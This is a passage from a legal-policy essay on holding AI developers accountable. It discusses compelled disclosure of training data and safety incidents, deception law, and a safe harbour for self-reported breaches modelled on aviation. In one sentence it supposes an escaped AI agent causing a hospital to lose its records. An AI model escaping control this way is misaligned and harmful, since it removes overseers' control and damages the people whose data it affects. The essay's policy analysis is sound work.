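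Compulsory disclosure is the most direct remedy, because a company can't avoid it by saying nothing, but it may face constitutional challenges in the United States. Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI describes xAI's suit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and the Fifth by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued and have posted their summaries. A requirement to report safety incidents would probably be easier to defend than one about training data, since it serves public safety and need not reveal how a company builds its models.

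Deception law already imposes some liability for omissions, because it covers half-truths. But a developer that never mentions its monitoring has told no half-truth, so this rule works best alongside mandatory disclosure.

Aviation has long protected people who report their mistakes in good faith. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided that it involved no crime or accident. An AI version would need similar limits, or a company could repeatedly report breaches and carry on testing as before. The protection should cover only a first breach that the company reports within days and then repairs, and it should reduce only what the company owes the state. A hospital that lost its records to an escaped AI agent would still need compensation, however promptly the developer reported the breach.

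The example company's rewritten pledge already helps here, because it requires the company to publish any such breach within 30 days of the test. If the company published an honest notice on time, the state would have very little to call deceptive, though the company would still owe its $200 million penalty. Its lawyers might prefer a pledge without the notice or the penalty, but they should be most reluctant to remove the notice.
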